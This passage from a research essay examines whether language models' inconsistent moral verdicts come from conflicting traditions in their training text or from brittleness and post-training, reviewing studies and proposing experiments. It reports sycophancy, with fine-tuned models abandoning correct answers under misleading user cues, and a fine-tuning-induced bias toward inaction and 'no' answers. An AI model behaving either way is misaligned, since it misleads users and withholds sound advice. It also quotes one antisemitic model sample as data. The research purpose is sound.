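- **Language.** Do answers in English, Chinese, German and Japanese agree?

They also gave the controversial American questions to 165 people, testing 84 on topic consistency and 81 on paraphrases. The large models were at least as consistent as the people on both measures. Fine-tuned models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. The difference was more than twofold for Llama 3 on topic consistency, but only about 17% for GPT-4o.

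The table shows topic inconsistency on the American questions. A score of 0 means the answers agreed completely, and the maximum is about 0.46.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The fine-tuned model scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. The base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1, a much smaller difference.

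This seems to count against inheritance. The base model had learned from a great deal of argument about euthanasia, so if conflicting text makes a model inconsistent, the base model should have been clearly less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights. But a large gap between the two topics appeared only after fine-tuning.

But a model can be inconsistent across a topic without contradicting itself. As Moore and colleagues point out, someone can consistently think that euthanasia is morally wrong but should be legal. Paraphrases test for contradiction more directly. Most base models were more consistent on those too, but Llama 3, despite its large gap on topics, was an exception.

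### How sharpening can look like new conflict

A more serious problem is that the score compares the probabilities of answers, so a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability under every wording scores as perfectly consistent, even though two answers sampled from it will conflict half the time. Moore and colleagues chose this measure because counting only the most probable answers would treat a small shift in probability that reverses the answer the same as a large one. That is a good reason, but the mixture formula also predicts an even split when two equally common sources disagree and the prompt favors neither. A base model could therefore inherit a severe conflict and still score well.

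Suppose fine-tuning adds no conflict and only makes a model more decisive, by multiplying the log-odds of every answer by ten. The table uses the standard Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for opposite certainties. Moore and colleagues used a variant of it as their score.

| Question | Stage | "Yes", first wording | "Yes", second wording | Divergence | Chance that one answer to each conflicts |
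|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a tie | Before | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Near a tie | After | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 79% |
| Clear leaning | Before | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 41% |
| Clear leaning | After | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.00 | under 1% |

Before fine-tuning, the model looks about equally consistent on both questions. Afterwards it looks very inconsistent on the question near a tie and perfectly consistent on the other, much like Llama 3 on euthanasia and women's rights. Sharpening alone can therefore produce the pattern that seemed to be evidence against inheritance.

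Sharpening is probably not the whole explanation for Llama 3, because the base model scored 0.1 to 0.2, which means its probabilities did move between questions. Moore and colleagues leave the cause open because they had no access to the fine-tuning data. Working out how much sharpening explains would require knowing how close each base model was to a tie on each question.

### Newer base models

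*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares base and fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, most of them about facts or reasoning. It adds misleading material to the prompts, such as "I think the answer is C", a distracting argument, or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. The table counts the cases in which a model answered the original prompt correctly but switched to the wrong answer that the added material suggested.

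| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts rather than rates, and a base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer correct answers to lose. Both versions also received the same chat-style prompts, which are less familiar to a base model. But the differences in the first four rows are still very large. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the internal signal specific to the misleading material was much weaker in these four models before fine-tuning. At least one kind of brittleness, measured on subjects that have little to do with ethics, therefore seems to come mostly from post-training.

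Qwen is the exception. Its developers used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be part of the reason, though their comparison cannot test it. If so, a base model can pick up an assistant's habits before its own post-training begins, and the boundary between pretraining and post-training is less clear than the test assumes.

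*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), one of the few recent comparisons on values, gave the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B situations in which two values conflict, such as security and independence in a dispute over government surveillance. For all ten values tested, both versions expressed more support for a value when the prompt assigned a persona that favored it, and less when the persona favored its rival.

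Fine-tuning had a larger effect on how the model responded to pressure. When a prompt demanded an immediate choice and warned of catastrophe, the base model prioritized power much more (+2.97) and universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, less (−1.87). In the fine-tuned version, the changes were +0.77 and +0.07.

Zhang and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because it covers only one pair of models. The result does suggest that a base model can express different moral outlooks when prompted, as the fragmentation hypothesis requires. But a model that argues for surveillance as a security official and against it as an activist is playing assigned roles, so its answers don't contradict each other.

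### Omission bias and the bias toward "no"

The evidence that post-training causes contradictory moral verdicts comes mainly from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In the first study, four models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine that set self-interest against the good of a group. The second study, with 474 people, used reworded dilemmas, and the third, with 491, used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

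The models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than the people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

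Most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", so reversing a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media reports that on the Reddit dilemmas, answers to a question and its reverse differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. Huang later built on this finding by separating the word "no" from its printed position.

A preference for inaction could be a moral view rather than a mistake. Many traditions hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model could have learned this from their writing. If the omission bias came from that writing, the base model should already have it.

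The fourth study reported in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) tested this with three versions of Llama 3.1: a pretrained version, a chatbot version, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not. This is evidence that neither bias was inherited from the pretraining text. Centaur's result also suggests that whether fine-tuning produces these biases depends on what the model learns from it.

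Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model toward what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot. This is plausible because someone who rates one answer at a time doesn't see that the model also answers "no" to the opposite question, and a cautious "no" might look sensible in each case.

The test covers only one family of models, and sharpening could also have affected its result. With a susceptibility of 0.2, Huang's formula gives a difference of 0.46 between two forms at a tie if the decisiveness parameter *s* is 0.2, but only 0.10 if *s* is 0.95. A bias in an indecisive base model could therefore be hard to see until fine-tuning makes the model's answers more decisive.

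### Biases that pretraining leaves behind

A bias can depend on pretraining even if the base model hardly shows it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual set of examples and on the other's. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by how a choice is framed.

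Itzhak and colleagues found that models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared fine-tuning examples, which suggests that pretraining contributed more to the biases than the fine-tuning examples did. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is best, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning examples 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

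Yet the base models showed very little bias on the three measures reported for both stages. One of them tests a form of belief bias, people's tendency to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. OLMo scored 0.00 on it before its original fine-tuning and 0.53 afterwards, while T5 went from 0.03 to 0.39. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out tendencies that differed between the pretrained models.

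This limits what the base-model test can rule out. If a base model already contradicts itself in the way its sources disagree, post-training can't be the original cause. But if the contradictions appear only after post-training, the pretraining text may still have determined where they appear. Itzhak and colleagues' results do not show that the text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture.

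Post-training has several steps, and comparing a model only before and after doesn't separate their effects. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models during post-training. Training on example answers generally established those values, and later training on preferences between answers rarely changed them. The study didn't measure contradictions, but its results are a reason to test for them after each step. If contradictions appeared right after training on example answers, the preferences of human raters could not be their original cause.

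### Training a model to argue

Post-training can also make a model more consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfill both duties in any of them. The model argued each dilemma from five points of view, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics. For each prompt, it wrote eight answers, compared every pair in both orders, and was rewarded for the ones it judged better argued.

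The model learned to sound more decisive, using words like "must" and "should" more often. It also changed its answers less often when the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas from another collection. But other results did not improve.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
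| Model sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The third row is the most relevant to inherited conflict. The trained model was less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options were reordered, but it sided with the party telling the story about as often as before. Anyone who tested only option order would have concluded that the model had become much more coherent.

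The training rewarded the model for arguing well from whichever of the five traditions the prompt assigned, and the model's style changed in a similar way for each. A model can therefore become more consistent on a standard test while it practices defending rival moral theories.

The researchers also tested the original model without further training, putting four carefully chosen examples in its prompt. The share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell to 2.1%, lower than after training. The examples did not alter the model, so any conflict it had learned was still there. Acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%.

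The study trained only one size of model, once for each version of the method. It also sampled the answers at random, so part of the improvement may reflect less variation between repeats. The trained model was more consistent only when giving verdicts. When it compared other people's arguments, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%.

### Corpora with one tradition or several

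Comparing existing models can't show where the contradictions come from, because the models differ in training text, architecture and post-training all at once. The decisive experiment would be to train matched models from scratch on different moral text and then give them all the same post-training. Itzhak and colleagues considered a similar design for cognitive biases and rejected it as "costly and unrealistic", which is true for large models. But Krestnikov trained small models on constructed corpora more than 500 times, including 218 runs on a single Apple computer.

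The corpora could describe life in an invented town. All of them would contain the same factual documents, including some disputed facts, and the same cases for moral judgment. One tradition might judge an act by the total harm it causes, another by whether it breaks a promise, and a third by duties to family. Only the moral commentary would differ:

- **One tradition.** Every writer applies the same rule and uses the same moral vocabulary.
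- **Intact rivals.** Each writer belongs to one of the three traditions and follows it throughout.
- **Remnants.** Each writer applies different traditions to different kinds of case, in a mixture of their vocabularies.
- **Unpatterned disagreement.** Verdicts on each case divide as they do among the intact rivals, but the experimenter assigns them to writers at random, so vocabulary does not predict the verdict.

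The corpora should be equally long, and the experimenter should train several models on each, since random seeds affect the results. The shared post-training would use only facts and arithmetic to teach the models to answer questions, so that it could not favor a tradition. Because base models are hard to question, the experimenter could test each model before and after post-training by having it complete sentences in the style of its corpus.

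The predictions below concern shifts in log-odds, since models trained on conflicting verdicts would flip more often simply by being closer to a tie.

| Explanation | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited conflict | Source cues shift moral verdicts in models trained on intact rivals, but not in those trained on one tradition | The difference between corpora remains |
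| Brittleness from pretraining | Neutral rewording shifts answers about equally in every model, on facts as well as morals | The shifts remain similar across corpora |
| Brittleness from post-training | Neutral rewording has little effect in any model | Its effect grows about equally in every model |
| Inherited conflict that post-training exposes | Models trained on different corpora behave similarly | Source cues start to shift verdicts, mainly in models trained on intact rivals |

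Models might both inherit conflict from their corpora and become more brittle after post-training. In that case, both effects should appear, and the experiment could measure each.

The last two corpora, intact rivals and unpatterned disagreement, help identify what kind of conflict matters. With no cue, models trained on either should be about equally close to a tie. A cue for one tradition should make the models trained on intact rivals consistent but do little for those trained on unpatterned disagreement. If a cue also fails to make the models trained on remnants consistent, that would fit MacIntyre's view that the conflict exists within individual writers as well as between them.

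Simple rules are easier to learn than real moral traditions, so a clear result in these models might not carry over to commercial ones. Researchers could get closer to commercial models by continuing to train a large existing base model on the four corpora. But that model's original training data would already include Kant, Mill and their critics, so no version would have learned only one tradition.

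## What each result would imply for the fragmentation hypothesis

The table below lists the possible results of comparing moral, factual, aesthetic and arithmetic questions. Few of them would settle whether the fragmentation hypothesis is true. The table assumes that the experimenter has subtracted the noise floor and matched the questions as well as possible. The last result concerns when a moral excess appears, so it can occur alongside some of the others.

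| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts are as stable as matched controls | General brittleness is enough to explain the contradictions | Whether matching removed an inherited effect | Add source cues |
| Less stable than settled controls, but equal to contested facts and aesthetics | Disagreement matters, and morality as such does not | Whether conflicting sources or simple uncertainty cause the flips | Compare the effect of cues in every subject |
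| Less stable than all controls, and verdicts follow source cues | Inheritance from rival traditions | Whether the model is only adapting to its audience | Keep one cue fixed and check whether choices fit one ranking |
| Less stable than all controls, with no such pattern | Something unusual about moral questions | Pluralism, vagueness, post-training or conflicted writers | Train small models on constructed corpora |
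| More stable than controls | Moral agreement, or post-training on ethics | Whether the model notices real moral differences | Test the base model, and add cases where the verdict should change |
| A moral excess appears only after post-training | Post-training created the conflict or exposed it | Which of the two happened | Swap post-training examples between base models |

### When moral questions are no worse than the controls

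If neutral rewording flipped 12% of a model's moral verdicts and 12% of its answers to matched non-moral questions, general brittleness would be enough to explain its moral contradictions. Only a large study could establish such a close match.

Factual and moral questions can also produce the same number of flips for different reasons. The factual answers might flip in no particular direction, while the moral verdicts shift toward whichever tradition the wording resembles. Source cues would reveal this difference, and they would be especially useful if the experimenter had matched questions on closeness to a tie, since that matching can remove an inherited effect.

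If moral verdicts are less stable than answers to settled questions but about as stable as answers to contested ones, disagreement among writers probably affects stability more than subject matter does. The model could still be inheriting incoherence wherever writers disagree. This result might disappoint a follower of MacIntyre, because MacIntyre thinks moral disputes are special in having no shared standard that could settle them, whereas historians arguing about who invented radio share some standards. But text prediction rewards a model for learning what each side writes, whether or not anyone could settle the dispute, so both kinds of dispute might produce equally unstable answers even if MacIntyre is right about people.

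*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that models already show inherited incoherence on contested subjects. Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model that prefers a reliable generator to some other good should also prefer an excellent generator to that good, so it should never choose the ladder statement less often as the statement improves. With reasoning off, models passed this test in 68% of comparisons about life and species, but in only 40% about religion and 38% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues reason that general imprecision would affect every category equally, so the models must be reproducing disagreements in their training text.

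That inference is premature. Huang's formula implies that an ordinary format bias has most of its effect near ties, so brittleness would be uneven across categories too. The categories are also tiny, with one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

### When moral questions are worse than every control

The best result for the fragmentation hypothesis would be that the model is more inconsistent on moral questions than on every control, and that its verdicts follow source cues. This result would be more convincing if the cues mentioned no audience that the model might tailor its verdicts to.

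*Do large language models rank moral values?* offers another way to look for rival traditions. Its five models compared violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, two at a time. A model with a single ranking that judges *x* worse than *y*, and *y* worse than *z*, should also judge *x* worse than *z*, but a model that draws on several rankings might not. Suppose three equally common traditions rank the violations *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy*, from worst to least bad. Two of the three rank *x* worse than *y*, two rank *y* worse than *z*, and two rank *z* worse than *x*. If the model follows a randomly chosen tradition on each question, its most common verdicts will form a cycle, even though each tradition's ranking is consistent.

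Such a mixture still obeys certain limits, including:

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. The study tested 60 sets of choices, covering five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. A single ranking fitted 60% of the sets, at least weakly, but a mixture of rankings fitted only 22%.

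This seems to be evidence against the idea that models draw on several intact traditions. However, the test relies on the mixture staying the same from one question to the next. In the formula for inherited conflict, the weight of each source depends on the prompt, so a question about a desecrated church might itself give religious writers more weight. Putting the same source cue before every question would make the test fairer. If the choices then fitted a single ranking for each cue, and the rankings differed between cues, this would be strong evidence that the model had learned coherent traditions. The study included no non-moral choices, so it doesn't show whether models rank moral violations less consistently than non-moral options such as hotels.

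A moral excess without any pattern would be harder to interpret. It could come from pluralism, vague questions, post-training that rewards caution about ethics, or training text by writers who are themselves conflicted, as MacIntyre thinks modern writers are. If defenders of the hypothesis treat verdicts that follow cues as evidence of rival traditions, and verdicts that don't as evidence of conflicted writers, then no moral excess could count against the hypothesis. They should decide beforehand which pattern they expect.

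### When moral questions are more stable

Moral verdicts could also turn out more stable than the controls, perhaps because developers trained the model heavily on ethical questions, or because Stout is right that people agree about far more than their arguments suggest.

A model's verdicts can also be stable because it misses changes in meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four older models agreed with people about 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study, but stopped agreeing when small wording changes altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. Such a model would do very well on a test that rewarded only unchanged verdicts, so the experimenter should include some changes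 that ought to alter the verdict.

### Do preferences become more coherent in larger models?

One widely discussed finding suggests that moral verdicts might become as stable as the controls, or more so, as models improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 chat models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ²:

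P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ does the same job as σ in Huang's formula. If this formula accurately predicts choices it was not fitted to, the model is choosing roughly as if it had one stable ranking.

The predictions improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, circular preferences fell below 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings were also similar across seven languages and several ways of phrasing the question.

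This is further evidence that conflict in the training text does not by itself make a model incoherent. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training text explains why capable models rank outcomes similarly. But their main measures of coherence combine moral and non-moral outcomes, so they can't show how the stability of moral preferences compares with that of other preferences.

Combining the two orders is a more serious problem because averaging removes the contradictions that a test of brittleness is supposed to count, whether they come from indifference or from a bias toward one letter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose, and note that combining the orders makes the utility model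 fit much better. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "no preference" when it could, which is consistent with this interpretation. However, a simple letter bias would also show up mainly near ties and cancel out in the average.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* shows how much inconsistency averaging can hide. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Expecting the ranking to stay the same is a demanding standard, since each ranking depends on 21 choices and one near-tie can alter it. In one case, however,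 the reversal almost inverted Grok's ranking.

Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that coherence grows with size. With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed their ladder test in 25.3% of comparisons, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. Reasoning helped all three, but the middle model still did best. Across all models and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5%, even though models nearly always recognized the better of two versions of the same statement.

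A model fails a comparison in the ladder test if its score dips even slightly once, but a model that always answered "A" would pass every comparison, because it would score 50% on all seven versions. The test is therefore a poor guide to which models are most coherent, although it does show that a utility model can fit well despite many local reversals.

Stable preferences may also have little influence outside the test that measured them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility rankings to seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of left-out choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred work written for a highly ranked outcome over work for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time,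 which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. So a model that is very consistent on forced moral choices may not apply the same values when it writes or gives advice.

### When the excess appears only after post-training

If an assistant shows a moral excess and its base model does not, post-training either created the conflict or exposed it. In the one such comparison by Ajayi and colleagues, post-training seems to have made preferences more coherent instead. GLM-4.5 passed the ladder test in 10.1% of comparisons as a base model and in 79.5% after post-training, with reasoning off.

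Much of this gap may come from the scoring. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by its probabilities, where tiny differences can create a dip, and the post-trained model by its A or B answers, which can easily tie. For both versions, a curve that never reversed direction explained about 96% of the variation in the results. Post-training may have made the model more decisive without changing its underlying ranking much.

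Researchers could test whether post-training creates a moral excess or exposes one by repeating Itzhak and colleagues' swap of fine-tuning examples with two base models whose assistants differ in moral excess. If the excess followed the examples, post-training would be the likely source, but if it followed the base model, something from pretraining would be responsible. They would need several random seeds, because bias scores in the original study varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did.

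### How much a result can teach

By Bayes' rule, how strongly a result should change someone's opinion depends on how much more likely the result is under one explanation than under the other. The probabilities here are invented and based on the assumption that a model's moral contradictions have a single main cause.

Almost everyone would expect moral verdicts to flip more often than answers to sums, so this result might have a probability of 0.9 under fragmentation and 0.8 under brittleness. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, observing it raises the probability of fragmentation only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%, so an experimenter could spend a lot of money on this comparison and learn almost nothing about which hypothesis is right.

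Now suppose that moral verdicts are less stable than all the controls and follow source cues. If this result has a probability of 0.6 under fragmentation and only 0.1 under brittleness, the probability of fragmentation rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%. If brittle models often go along with whatever tradition a prompt mentions, 0.3 might be fairer than 0.1, and the probability of fragmentation falls to 67%. Adding the arithmetic result as further evidence would count it twice, because arithmetic is already one of the controls.

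Value pluralism changes the figures considerably. The last column gives fragmentation, brittleness and pluralism a one-third chance each to begin with.

| Result | If fragmentation | If brittleness | If pluralism | Fragmentation, from 50% | Fragmentation, from 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More moral flips than arithmetic flips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 53% | 35% |
| Less stable than all controls, follows cues | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 86% | 60% |
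| Less stable than all controls, no pattern | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 14% |

Pluralism gets 0.3 in the second row because a cue could draw a model's attention to one of several genuine values. That result mostly rules out brittleness, which falls to 10%, but leaves pluralism at 30%, close to where it started. In the last row, pluralism becomes the most likely explanation, at 57%.

Distinguishing fragmentation from pluralism would require a different experiment, such as training a model on a single intact tradition like the hypothetical village's.

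### Brittleness may itself be inherited

The distinction between inherited incoherence and brittleness can seem artificial, since models learn nearly everything from people, and people are sensitive to wording too. For example, many people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Itzhak and colleagues found that pretraining shapes biases of this kind more than fine-tuning examples do. A model's brittleness might therefore come from the same text as its moral vocabulary.

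Even if a model inherits a habit from human writing, the fragmentation hypothesis also requires a conflict between sources. If nearly all writers react to "survival" and "mortality" in the same way, a model can learn the habit without learning any disagreement. The habit should then persist whichever tradition a cue suggests, and it should affect questions on which the traditions agree. The effects of an inherited conflict should depend on which tradition is cued and should not appear on questions where the traditions agree.

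Some wording is both framing and a source cue. "Fetus" and "unborn child" can refer to the same thing, but each is typical of one side in the abortion debate. If switching between them flips a verdict, it may be impossible to tell from that question alone whether the framing or the source cue caused the flip.

### Stable verdicts may rest on incompatible premises

MacIntyre's examples are about conflicting premises. A model could condemn the same lie every time but sometimes reason that lying breaks a duty and other times that this lie does harm. A test that counts only flipped verdicts would miss the conflict.

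Some evidence suggests that models combine premises in this way. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about moral scenarios in four steps. A scoring model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions from one step to the next, and about one response in six kept the same leading theory throughout. These changes may be small, because the leading theory averaged only 24 to 29 points at a given step, and an even split would give each theory 20.

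Using several moral theories is not necessarily incoherent either. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, requiring a single theory lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4% when the models reasoned step by step. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that advanced models gave more duty-based reasons in balanced trolley problems and more consequence-based reasons in unbalanced ones. A sensible person might do the same, since the number of lives at stake can't settle a choice between one life and another but may matter when choosing between one life and fifty.

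Looking inside models hasn't yet settled the question. In the OLMo family of models, Reblitz-Richardson found that concepts such as care and loyalty had distinct internal directions that overlapped modestly. Their average similarity was about 0.22, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This suggests the models had learned distinct but related moral concepts, rather than a single moral scale or completely isolated pieces. Such concepts can belong to one coherent outlook or to several rival ones, so the result fits either possibility.

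The fragmentation hypothesis, as defined here, is about contradictory verdicts, so it doesn't apply when a model's verdicts are stable. A broader hypothesis that covered the premises a model states would need its own test. For example, if a model condemns one lie because lying is always wrong, the experimenter could ask it about lying to a murderer who is looking for a victim. If the model approves of that lie, it has contradicted its premise, even if it gives the same two verdicts every time. The experimenter should also test the reasons the model gives for its factual answers, since it may contradict those just as often.

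### A model's behavior may not bear on MacIntyre's thesis

MacIntyre wrote about people and societies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *After Virtue* diagnoses a culture in which people use moral language to manipulate one another's attitudes and choices. If a language model contradicts itself about euthanasia, that is no evidence that its users have lost any moral understanding.

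This objection is largely correct. The hypothesis about models takes MacIntyre's thesis as a premise, but a successful prediction would support the thesis only weakly, because text by intact rival communities could have the same effect. A failed prediction would not refute the thesis either, since post-training might have removed the conflict. The models that missed the difference between rightly and wrongly convicted prisoners are another reason not to draw conclusions about people from a model's verdicts.

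Models trained only on old text might allow a closer test of MacIntyre's historical claim. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on text from before 1913, so restricting a model to one period is feasible. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. This is a single sample, and the prompt named the topic, but it shows how a phrase can bring out an attitude from the training text.

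A dividing line of 1913 is much too late to test MacIntyre's hypothesis. He blames moral fragmentation on the failure of Enlightenment philosophers, so the useful comparison would be between text written before and after the Enlightenment. There may be too little of the earlier text to train a capable model. Even if there were enough, the later text would also cover more countries, religions and political disputes, any of which could make a model less consistent without any moral tradition having been lost.
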